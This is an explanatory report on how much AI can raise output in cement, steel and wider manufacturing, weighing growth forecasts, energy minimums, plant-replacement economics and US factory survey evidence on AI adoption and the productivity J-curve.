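# AI in Heavy Industry and Weapons Production: How Far Physical Bottlenecks Limit the Gains

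## The two positions and the economics they rest on

Artificial intelligence already writes software and proves theorems, but informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more about how much it will raise the output of steelworks, mines and ammunition plants. Economic growth today is about 2 per cent a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push it to 10 or 15 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, wrote of 30 per cent and beyond. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote both forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and think 4 to 5 per cent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

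These forecasts concern AGI, meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. On one view, labour has been the limit on physical production. Factories can make more machines but not more workers to run them, so AI and robots that replace people would remove the limit. The extreme case is full automation, in which machines do every task needed for production, including physical ones. On the other view, output depends on plant, energy, materials, permits and whichever tasks AI does worst, and abundant, cheap AI leaves most of these constraints unchanged.

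In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI progress would not end the argument. Even in a scenario where AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected economic growth of only about 4 per cent.

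### Growth rates and levels

An economy that grows steadily follows the formula output = starting output × e^(gt), where t is the time in years, e is the constant 2.718 and g is the growth rate. Because g is in the exponent, small differences in it lead to large differences in output. Output doubles in 0.693/g years, which is 35 years at 2 per cent growth, three and a half years at 20 per cent and one year at 69 per cent. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth this requires. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent.

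A level gain is a one-off rise in output that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. Suppose two countries have equal output and both grow at 2 per cent a year. AI raises Northland's output by 20 per cent once, and raises Southland's growth rate to 4 per cent. Northland stays ahead for nine years, but after 35 years Southland produces about 1.7 times as much as Northland, and the gap is still widening.

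For rival states, the difference between a one-time gain in output and faster growth could be enormous. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that a rival can neither catch up nor credibly resist. If two states start with equal output, a one-time gain of 20 per cent gives one of them 1.2 times the other's output, and that ratio does not increase with time. Growth of 20 per cent a year against 2 per cent doubles the ratio roughly every four years. This arithmetic only concerns whether a rival can catch up, and a country with a tenth of its rival's output might still be able to resist.

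### Intelligence, workers and machines

Arguments about AI and production often run together being smarter, having more workers and having more machines. A standard formula keeps them apart. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the version

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is labour and K is the stock of capital goods: machines, buildings and equipment used to produce other things. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. An engineer who finds a better process raises A. AI copies in the office and robots on the shop floor add to L, even though an accountant would book the robots as equipment. More lathes and furnaces add to K. Doubling L alone raises output by 62 per cent, doubling K alone by 23 per cent, and doubling both doubles it.

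Greater intelligence helps only if there is a better method to find and someone then builds the technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that futurists have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Something other than a shortage of very able workers may be holding a given technology back.

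The formula also makes an assumption about how easily workers can replace machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers use only about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, like drivers and lorries, and those with σ above 1 are substitutes. The formula above sets σ to exactly 1, so a thousandfold increase in workers with no more machines raises output 126-fold. If σ is 0.5 and the starting shares are the same, output can never rise more than 3.3-fold, however many workers are added. Much of the dispute depends on the value of σ, and nobody knows it well. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) choose 0.5 for substitution between tasks, while noting that estimates fall on both sides of 1.

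The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates complements with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Making writing 100 times faster might only double this economy's output. If a think-piece and a building each took an hour to produce, the time for the pair would fall from two hours to 1.01. Construction would then be the weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti have built a growth model around such tasks.

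People who expect fast growth answer that the stock of machines can grow, because machines make machines. How quickly it can grow depends on capital intensity, the value of plant needed for each unit of yearly output. If $2 million of plant produces $1 million of new plant a year, after paying for materials and repairs, an owner who reinvests everything can expand the plant by 50 per cent a year. Today that owner would soon run out of people to hire, but hiring would no longer limit growth if robots and AI workers, which factories can also produce, did the work. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industrial accounts that a fully automated economy could double in about a year.

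The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that much then depends on returns to scale. Once labour drops out of the formula, output depends only on things that investment can increase. If doubling all of them exactly doubles output, growth is steady. If output less than doubles, growth fades, and if it more than doubles, growth accelerates without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu think acceleration is likely because a larger economy also pays for more research. They estimate that growth would accelerate even if doubling the machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, raised output by only about 60 per cent.

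### The cost-share rule

A task's cost share is the part of a product's total cost that goes to that task. Multiplying this share by the proportional cut in the task's cost gives a quick estimate of how much a factory saves when AI makes the task cheaper. If a steel company spends 10 per cent of its costs on design, purchasing and paperwork, and AI halves the cost of that work, the cost of making a tonne of steel falls once, by 5 per cent. If the change takes ten years, costs fall by about half a percentage point a year and then stop falling.

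Hulten's theorem applies the same reasoning to whole economies. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10 per cent less productive, and total output falls by 2 per cent. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's impact from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each.

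MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs behind estimates of AI's effect on TFP. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect tasks worth 20 per cent of GDP, that using it is profitable in 23 per cent of those, that it saves 27 per cent on average and that labour's share is 53.5 per cent. Multiplying these gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 per cent in the same formula and get 6.8 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the inputs, but even the larger one is less than one point a year.

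The rule works for small changes, and the change from AI may not be small. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts a productivity gain of 175 per cent per task into the formula and gets a gain of 20 per cent over a decade. But work done 2.75 times as fast costs 64 per cent less, and using that cost reduction instead gives about 7 per cent. The two inputs are nearly equal when the improvement is small. Here they differ almost threefold, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

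Cost shares also change. After the steel company halves its office costs, they make up only 5.3 per cent of a smaller bill, so halving them again saves 2.6 per cent. Even free office work could never save more than the original 10 per cent, as long as the company makes steel in the same way. But its methods might change, and today's shares reflect plants that engineers designed around people. Wages may be a modest part of a machine shop's costs, but if the shop closes at night because it has no crew, an automated crew would get far more out of the machines, which account for much of the shop's other costs.

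The rule breaks down most seriously when factories can mass-produce the input that got cheaper. Cheap robots make it cheaper to build robots, and the larger economy can afford more of them, so a saving that seemed to raise only the level of output also raises its growth rate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out a related effect through research, in which productivity growth could double if more fields come to rely on heavy computing. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds little by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back in their model and a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of knowledge without permanently raising its growth. However, they leave out advances in robotics, which is a large omission for anyone interested in factories.

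### The Clancy–Besiroglu debate

Most later arguments revisit points that Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discussed in *The Great Inflection?* in June 2023. Clancy is an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu was then associate director of Epoch, a group that researches trends in AI. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or around 20 per cent a year, sustained for a decade or more. Assuming that AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

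Besiroglu's case starts with population growth. For most of history, a richer society fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas made society richer still. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when extra output stopped leading to extra people. AI workers would restart the loop, because money can buy more of them. Besiroglu thinks electricity and computers never restarted it because neither could fully replace a person.

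Clancy replied with a model in which inventing anything requires completing every task on a long list. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced people move to the other half, invention goes twice as fast. But Clancy also assumes that invention gets harder, so that every task takes 1 per cent more work each year, and the speed-up from a single round of automation would gradually wear off. If machines instead take over 1 per cent of the tasks every year, automation offsets the rising difficulty and growth stays at a steady 2 per cent. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines took over from dockers, assembly workers and the clerks who did calculations by hand, and America's growth rate hardly changed.

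Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI in the same way. Robots may lag behind software. Some industries will lack raw materials, and others will lack data, since an AI may have to learn a trade at an apprentice's pace. Crops take time to grow, and builders need planning permission. Clancy argues that these bottlenecks add up, without claiming that any one of them would be enough on its own.

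Besiroglu asked how much of the economy such obstacles cover. If AI could do 75 per cent of tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs, but chip factories could supply that many. A bottleneck would therefore have to cover at least a quarter of all tasks to matter. Where experiments take time, engineers could launch a hundred rockets at once instead of one a year. He argued that anyone who names a scarce resource should have to show that it is vital, that even advanced technology could hardly replace it, and that great effort could not raise its supply about tenfold.

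This is a useful test, but it leaves out speed. A material whose supply can rise tenfold in thirty years passes easily, but an economy that depended on it would grow by only about 8 per cent a year. The important measure is lead time, the wait between ordering a machine or plant and being able to use it. Clancy's appeal to history is also limited, because machines took over work gradually during the past century, which offers little guidance on what happens if they take over nearly all of it at once. Clancy grants that automating everything would produce the feedback Besiroglu describes.

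Binder goes a little too far in concluding that forecasts of slow growth are really forecasts that full automation will not happen. Moll and Imas list other conditions for fast growth, including that no scarce physical input absorbs spending and that firms find buyers for all the extra output. Not all optimists think full automation is necessary, either. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20 per cent once AI does 30 per cent of economically useful tasks.

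### Theorems and productivity in 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September.

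The latest official figures on American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, came out eighteen days after the Riemann proof. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts third-quarter growth for businesses outside farming at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the highest in six years. Quarterly figures are volatile, so a better guide is the change over a full year, which was 2.4 per cent, against an average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, had been below that average.

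AI's effect on these numbers is hard to see. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits investment in equipment and research, and workers staying in their jobs long enough to become good at them.

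The cost-share rule partly resolves the puzzle. Proving theorems accounts for almost none of the cost of a tonne of steel, so doing it brilliantly saves very little. The 2026 figures are consistent with both positions, since AI has yet to replace most of the people who make and move physical things. Manufacturing has not shared in the modest national gain. Its output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019.

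## Cement and steel

Building more factories, power stations or data centres requires cement and steel. Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a tonne of either, which allows a rough estimate of the most that software could ever improve an existing plant. It is a separate question whether that minimum also limits how fast output can grow.

### Making cement

Cement is the grey powder that binds sand and gravel into concrete. Workers quarry limestone, crush it, mix it with clay and grind the mixture to a powder. Hot exhaust gas warms the powder on its way into the kiln, a long rotating steel tube. At around 900°C the limestone breaks down and releases carbon dioxide, and at around 1,450°C what remains fuses into hard lumps called clinker. Mills then grind the cooled clinker with gypsum and other powders. Clinker makes up 74 per cent of the average European cement, according to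 the *Cement factsheet* (2026) from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Making clinker takes most of the energy used in cement production. Bolson, Sarfraz, Drewniok and colleagues modelled 3,738 possible raw material mixtures in *Assessing minimum energy requirements and emissions for different raw material compositions* (2025). They found that the chemical reactions alone need 1,600 to 1,760 megajoules (MJ) per tonne of clinker. Heating the raw material as well raises this to a practical minimum of 2,950 to 3,110 MJ.

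Good kilns are already close to the practical minimum for heat use. According to the Joint Research Centre, the most efficient type uses 3,000 to 4,000 MJ per tonne. In CemNet's *An easy way to reduce thermal carbon emissions*, the consultant Jim O'Brien puts the average for 25 large producers at 3,472 MJ in 2017, down from 3,748 in 2000, with little change since 2012. An average kiln could therefore cut its heat use by 10 to 15 per cent before reaching the minimum. Software could not achieve all of that saving, because some of the excess heat dries damp stone or escapes through the kiln's walls.

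Going lower would take different equipment or a different recipe. Bolson and colleagues think such changes could lower the practical minimum to between 1,850 and 2,500 MJ. The industry association Cembureau is less hopeful about the near future. Its *Thermal Energy Efficiency* describes breakthroughs in kiln heat use as "not yet in sight".

### AI in the kiln and in the concrete

Kiln operators cannot see exactly what is happening inside the kiln, and the stone and fuel vary from hour to hour. Because under-burnt clinker is costly, they run the kiln hotter, with more air and fuel than it usually needs. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) describes a controller, not yet used to run a working kiln, that would trim this safety margin by recommending more exact settings.

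A Nippon Steel subsidiary runs a cement plant at Muroran, in northern Japan, with control software from the engineering company ABB. In ABB's *Nippon Steel cement plant reports energy and quality improvements*, the subsidiary reports that the plant used 2.2 per cent less heat per tonne and that its operators intervened about 80 per cent less often. ABB compared the plant's performance with and without the software, which is better than a before-and-after comparison, but ABB sells the software.

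McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence helps cut emissions and costs in cement plants* reports a much larger figure, with gains of up to 10 per cent in both throughput and energy efficiency at one plant. This is a poor guide to the typical kiln, because an average kiln that cut its heat use by 10 per cent would have almost nothing left to save before it reached the practical minimum. The technology is also no longer unusual, and the cement producer Titan Group (2026) has installed AI-driven optimisers at all its cement plants.

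AI can also find concrete recipes that need less cement. In *Accelerated Design and Deployment of Low-Carbon Concrete for Data Centers* (2022), researchers trained a generative model on existing recipes and used it to generate new ones with a smaller carbon footprint. They cast and crushed samples of five, all of which exceeded the required strength. The concrete supplier Ozinga then adapted the recipes to local materials, and builders used the resulting concrete at a Meta data centre in DeKalb, Illinois.

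Meta's later work uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing experiments when each one is slow. In *Sustainable Concrete via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), a statistical model predicts how a recipe's strength will develop over time and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The researchers test the recipes that look most likely to improve the trade-off between strength and carbon, feed the measurements back into the model and repeat. *BOxCrete* (2026), from Meta and the University of Illinois, is an open-source version.

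The method reduces the number of tests but doesn't make concrete set faster. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and they also want to know how it will hold up after 50 years.

These recipes affect output as well as emissions. If builders needed 20 per cent less cement for each cubic metre of concrete, the same kilns could supply enough cement for 25 per cent more concrete. That would be a large level gain for an industry whose kilns have barely improved since 2012, but it would depend on what replaced the cement. Common substitutes include fly ash from coal-fired power stations and slag from blast furnaces, whose supply depends on other industries, and too much substitution changes how the concrete performs.

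### What AI could take off the cost

The consultancy Ecorys (2018) surveyed 15 European cement companies about their production costs. Energy made up 24 per cent, labour 22, raw materials 14, maintenance 13, gypsum and other additions 6, financing 6 and everything else 15. Other surveys give rather different splits, partly because only some include the cost of the plant itself.

Under the cost-share rule, the saving at Muroran is very small. A little over half of a European producer's energy bill goes on electricity, so kiln fuel is about 11 per cent of total costs. Using 2.2 per cent less fuel lowers total costs by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or roughly 11 cents on a tonne that costs €48 to produce, the European average in 2012.

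The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects larger savings. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that proven uses of AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. If this means 3 to 10 per cent of the energy bill, a cement company would save 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of its total costs.

Labour offers more room for savings. Halving the labour bill would save 11 per cent of total costs, and removing it would save 22 per cent. If removing it took ten years, costs would fall by about 2.5 per cent a year and then stop falling. Cutting labour would not produce much more cement from the same plant, because a kiln, unlike many machine shops, already runs day and night.

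Climate policy could easily outweigh all of this. Making a tonne of clinker releases 526 kilograms of carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, however well the operator controls the fire. The Joint Research Centre describes one path to nearly carbon-free European cement that would raise the production cost to €117 a tonne by 2050, more than double today's level.

### Why old kilns survive

New kilns are more efficient than old ones, but owners have little reason to replace old kilns quickly. Ecorys cites a 2010 IEA estimate that cement from a conventional plant costs €66 a tonne, of which about €30 (45 per cent) pays for the plant. A company will build a new plant only if it expects to recover the full €66, but the owner of an old kiln has already paid for it and only has to cover running costs. At a price of €66 a tonne, the old kiln is worth keeping until it costs about 80 per cent more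 to run than a new one.

Even very wasteful kilns can pass that test. Some older kilns take in the raw material as a wet slurry and have to boil off the water. Natural Resources Canada puts their typical fuel use at 6.0 gigajoules (GJ, or thousand MJ) per tonne of clinker, against 3.6 for a modern kiln with several preheating stages. But fuel and power together make up only about €11 of the €66, so using two-thirds more fuel adds at most €7. The wet kiln would still cost about €43 a tonne to run. This rough calculation ignores repairs and carbon prices, but it helps explain why Europe is only now phasing out its last wet kilns.

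A new kiln also needs a nearby quarry that has enough limestone for decades and that the neighbours and the authorities will accept. Building standards slow changes to the product. Where a standard specifies the ingredients of concrete rather than its performance, a builder can't simply switch to a recipe that tests well in a laboratory.

The market is mostly local too. Cement is cheap and heavy, and Ecorys found that plants sell most of it within a few hundred kilometres. Companies usually size their plants for local demand, so a better plant in one region does little to displace a worse one 1,000 kilometres away. Coastal plants are an exception. Spain imported over half a billion euros' worth of clinker in 2007. After its building boom collapsed, it became a large exporter, mainly because its producers had idle kilns close to ports.

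European cement makers were short of customers for much of this period. Sales of Portland cement, the standard type, fell from €17.7 billion in 2007 to €9.7 billion in 2016, a decline that even perfect kiln control would not have reversed.

### Two ways to make steel

Iron ore is iron chemically bound to oxygen, and most of the energy in steelmaking goes into separating them. In the traditional route, a blast furnace burns coke (baked coal), which supplies the heat and carries off the oxygen. This produces liquid iron containing about 5 per cent carbon. A second vessel, the basic oxygen furnace, blows oxygen through the iron to burn off most of the carbon, which turns the iron into steel and releases enough heat to melt some scrap. A plant that does all this on one site is called an integrated mill.

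The other route starts with metal already separated from its ore. An electric arc furnace melts scrap, sometimes mixed with direct reduced iron, which producers make from ore, usually with natural gas. Plants built around these furnaces are called minimills.

Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000), in *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, calculated the least energy that each step of steelmaking could use. Steel from pure ore needs at least 8.6 GJ per tonne, and steel from pure scrap at least 1.3 GJ. They then added unavoidable complications, such as impurities in the ore, to get practical minimums. The table sets their results beside the figures for cement. Its figure for the steel industry's actual energy use is an average for America, Europe and Japan around the year 2000.

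| GJ per tonne | Actual use | Practical minimum | Physical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement clinker | 3.5 | 2.95–3.11 | 1.6–1.76 |
| Liquid iron from a blast furnace | 13–14 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Steel from a basic oxygen furnace | 10.5–11.5 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Steel from an electric arc furnace | 2.1–2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Hot rolling into sheet | 2.0–2.4 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Steel from a basic oxygen furnace takes less energy per tonne to make than the iron that goes into it, because part of each tonne is melted scrap.

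Steel had larger potential energy savings than cement, at 22 to 29 per cent for steel from a basic oxygen furnace and over half for hot rolling. But much of the saving requires rebuilding plants. Rolling mills use so much energy partly because the steel cools after casting and needs reheating. Sending it to the rollers while it is still hot would cut rolling energy by about 80 per cent. AI could help schedule this, but the rolling mill has to be close to the casting machine.

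The steel industry's average energy use fell from about 50 GJ per tonne in the 1960s to 20.95 GJ in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent a year, according to *Energy use in the steel industry* by worldsteel, the global trade association. These totals are not directly comparable with the figures in the table, which leave out cokemaking and the losses in generating electricity.

Switching from ore to scrap saves far more than any control system could, but a fast-growing economy has too little scrap to rely on. Scrap comes from old rails, buildings and appliances. Suppose that all steel comes back as scrap after 30 years. If steel output grows by 2 per cent a year, scrap can supply 55 per cent of it. If output grows by 20 per cent a year, scrap can supply less than half of 1 per cent, because the world made so much less steel 30 years earlier. The industrial boom that optimists expect would have to make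 almost all its steel from ore.

### Fewer hours per tonne

AI control in steel mills works much as it does in cement plants. For instance, software predicts temperatures inside the blast furnace or calculates how much scrap and lime to add to a batch. The IEA's estimate of 3 to 10 percent energy savings covers energy-intensive industries in general, but it is a reasonable guide for steel. The IEA says many firms lack the data and digital skills to use these tools.

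By the time generative AI arrived, American mills had already cut about nine-tenths of the labour that a ton of steel took in the 1950s, which leaves less for AI to save. A ton took nearly 15 hours of work in the 1950s and around two by 2010, according to NPR's *Productivity advances increase profits, kill jobs* (2010). FEE's *Increased Productivity is Eliminating Steel Industry Jobs, Not Imports* (2018) quotes an analyst's figures of 10.1 hours in the 1980s, 1.5 by 2018 and half an hour at some minimills.

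Progress has since slowed. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* shows that total hours in iron and steel mills fell from 376 million in 1987 to 176 million in 2016 and were still 176 million in 2024.

Higher productivity in American steelmaking lowered prices and employment but did not raise output. Mills produced 130 million tons in 1960 and 110 million in 2000, when they had a fifth as many workers.

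### How minimills changed American steel

*Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) provides the best evidence on how a better method spreads through heavy industry. It uses confidential census records for individual American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. The period suits the question because the industry made much the same products throughout, so productivity rose through better ways of making steel, with little contribution from new kinds of steel.

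The economists first estimated how much steel a plant should produce from its labour, materials and equipment. A plant that produced more than this had higher total factor productivity. A simple comparison of plants would be biased because weak plants close and drop out of the data, and because managers who expect a good year buy more inputs. The economists corrected for both by using each plant's investment to infer what its managers expected. They also adjusted for product prices, since integrated mills sold more of the expensive sheet steel and would otherwise have looked more productive than they were.

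With these corrections, minimills were about 7.5 per cent more productive than integrated mills. The gap remained when Collard-Wexler and De Loecker compared plants owned by the same company in the same year, so better senior management is unlikely to explain it. They estimate that foreign competition could account for at most a third of the industry's productivity growth.

They then traced where that growth came from. Industry TFP, with bigger plants counting for more, rose by 22 per cent over the four decades:

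- 23 per cent of the rise came from production moving from integrated mills to minimills.
- 28 per cent came from productivity growth among the minimills, mostly as individual plants improved.
- 30 per cent came from changes among the integrated mills, as weak ones closed and strong ones took a larger share of the market.
- 19 per cent came from integrated mills that stayed open and improved.

The first two items add up to 51 per cent of the growth, which is the new technology's direct contribution. Another method in the same study gives 44 per cent. The technology also contributed indirectly. Minimills could make bars long before they could make good sheet, so they drove the weaker bar producers out of business. An integrated mill that made only sheet in 1963 was much more likely to be open in 2002 than one that made only bars.

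No integrated mill converted to a minimill. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker treat switching as impossible in this industry, and the better method spread slowly, through newly built plants. Minimills made 24 per cent of America's hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40 per cent in 1982 and 81 per cent in 2002. In sheet steel, they still had only about 15 per cent of the market in 1997.

The gains were also modest. Productivity rose 22 per cent in 39 years, or about half a per cent a year, in one of the fastest-improving parts of American manufacturing. The economists count materials as an input, so their figure is lower than TFP based on labour and capital alone, but a rough conversion still gives only about 1.1 per cent a year. The new technology did not bring lasting acceleration either. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Productivity growth craters in iron and steel mill industry* (2016) reports that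 TFP growth in these mills slowed from 2 per cent a year in the decade to 1999 to 0.6 per cent in the decade to 2007.

Minimills that were already open improved a good deal, probably as their workers learned to make higher-quality steel. This gives some reason to expect more from AI, which might speed up such learning while a technology is young and there is a lot left to learn. AI would have less to offer a blast furnace, which engineers have been refining for generations.

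### China's build-up

China shows how fast the same industries can grow. Its cement output rose from 1,361 million tonnes in 2007 to 2,350 million in 2015, according to industry figures cited by Ecorys. It grew about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in about ten years. The increase alone was almost six times the European Union's total output in 2015.

China's steel output grew even faster, from about 130 million tonnes in 2000 to about 640 million in 2010. That is about 17 per cent a year, doubling output in a little over four years. The rate is close to the 20 per cent that Clancy and Besiroglu called explosive, and China sustained it for a decade in one of the heaviest industries.

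Chinese companies expanded cement and steel production mostly by building a great many kilns and furnaces of kinds that engineers already understood, so the growth didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. Banks and local governments supplied money and land, and officials who wanted growth approved the projects. There were buyers for the output because hundreds of millions of people were moving to cities that needed housing, roads and railways. The companies could also hire from a huge rural workforce, which gave them something like the plentiful labour that robots are supposed to provide.

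Fast growth also makes the slow replacement of plants less of a problem. If plants last 40 years and total capacity stays constant, only a quarter of capacity is less than ten years old. If capacity grows by 17 per cent a year, about 80 per cent of it is less than ten years old, even if no plants close. American minimills had to push older competitors out of a shrinking market, but in a fast-growing market a better design could make up most of the industry within a decade.

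### Efficiency and output

As sceptics argue, AI cannot make existing cement and steel plants much more efficient. The measured savings are small, and the plants already operate near the physical minimum for energy use. American steelmakers have also already cut most of their labour. Output could still grow quickly, because a country can build more plants, and the energy calculations do not limit how many.

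The cost-share rule can miss an effect on growth. Suppose a cement plant costs €200 to build for each tonne of annual capacity, sells its cement for €60 a tonne and spends €48 a tonne on production. An owner who reinvests the €12 surplus can expand capacity by 6 per cent a year. If automation removes the labour bill, roughly €10 a tonne, the surplus nearly doubles and can fund growth of 11 per cent a year. If robots also halve the cost of building new plants, growth can reach 22 per cent a year. The €200 is only illustrative, and competition would probably push the price down. But what counts as a one-off saving of 22 per cent under the cost-share rule can raise output by much more if the owner reinvests it in new kilns.

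Introducing a new process is harder to speed up than building another plant that uses an existing one. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, energy technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took over 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market. AI might shorten the research considerably, but someone would still have to build a full-scale plant, find out what goes wrong and persuade customers to trust the product.

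China's record is also a limited guide to how fast the whole world could expand, because China could buy iron ore from Australia and Brazil and some of its equipment from Europe and Japan. World steel output grew by only about 5 per cent a year over the same decade. If every country tried to expand at 17 per cent, mining, shipping and equipment production would have to grow about that fast as well.

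## Factories that already use AI and robots

Steelmakers had to build new plants to adopt the minimill, because they could not convert an integrated mill into one. AI should spread more easily, since a factory can add it to machines it already owns. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that American manufacturers that did this became less productive at first.

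### The productivity J-curve

The economists helped the US Census Bureau write questions for a compulsory 2021 survey and analysed the answers from about 28,500 plants. The questions covered six uses of AI, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and technologies such as machine vision. The economists also used records on about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and tax data on the survivors' growth through 2021. The AI in this study predated generative AI and mostly made predictions, such as which parts were defective or when a machine would break down.

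The theory of the productivity J-curve explains how a useful technology can make a factory less productive for a while. Suppose 100 workers make 100 pumps a day. The factory buys a camera system that looks for defects, and ten of the workers spend a year labelling images, fitting cameras and rewriting procedures. Output falls to 90 pumps for the same wages, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. Part of this fall is only an accounting problem, because the ten workers are creating valuable procedures and skills that statisticians don't count as output. The rest is a real loss, because the new system rejects good pumps, engineers stop the line to adjust it, and managers keep extra stock in case it fails. Once the system works, the ten workers go back to making pumps and the factory produces 108 a day. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in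 the shape of a J.

McElheran and colleagues estimated the productivity dip in three ways, each comparing plants or firms one standard deviation apart in AI use, roughly the gap between an average user and a heavy one. In one comparison, of otherwise similar plants in 2021, the heavier user had 1.3 per cent lower total factor productivity (TFP). In another, which followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2 per cent.

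The third estimate compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The second group used more AI. If AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use, the difference in productivity between the groups gives an estimate of AI's effect, which was a 44 per cent fall in TFP.

That figure is a poor guide to factories in general because it describes only the plants that AI expertise led to use AI more heavily. These made up about 3 per cent of the sample, and few were highly digitised. The other two estimates probably understate the loss, since errors in measuring AI use bias them towards zero, but a loss of a few per cent is far more believable for a typical adopter. The third method also showed plants accumulating half-finished goods, buying robots and cutting staff, which suggests that much of the loss was real disruption.

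The later gains were small. Over the four years after 2017, employment grew 0.8 per cent more at heavier users than at other firms, revenue 0.5 per cent more and revenue per worker 0.3 per cent more. That extra growth in revenue per worker would offset less than a fifth of a 2 per cent productivity loss. The comparison is rough because the two productivity measures differ, and it overstates AI's benefits because it excludes firms that closed. The data show a dip and the start of a recovery, but nobody yet knows whether the average factory gained overall.

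The estimates imply that firms under about 13 years old gained from the start, while older ones lost. In the next four years, extra growth in revenue per worker was about 2 per cent for the very youngest firms, compared with 0.3 per cent for a firm of average age. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less, and plants that make a few products in a continuous flow apparently did too. Workshops that make small batches to order give AI too few repeated cases to learn from.

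Older plants seem to have lost productivity partly because they dropped established management habits as they took up AI. For example, they stopped having shop-floor workers review performance figures and stopped making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping such habits explains about half of the productivity loss at plants more than 25 years old.

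The average American plant in the survey was 29 years old, so the dip is a serious obstacle to quick gains there. It would matter less in an industry growing as fast as China's steel industry once did, where most plants are new and have few established practices to change.

### How many factories use AI

In 2021, 22.8 per cent of American plants used at least some AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). However, AI covered only about 8 per cent of production. When the Census Bureau asked managers what limited their use of AI, 43 per cent named cost and 28 per cent said they could find no use for it.

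The U.S. Census Bureau now surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results, which show that 24.6 per cent of all American businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found from the October release that the figure was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees.

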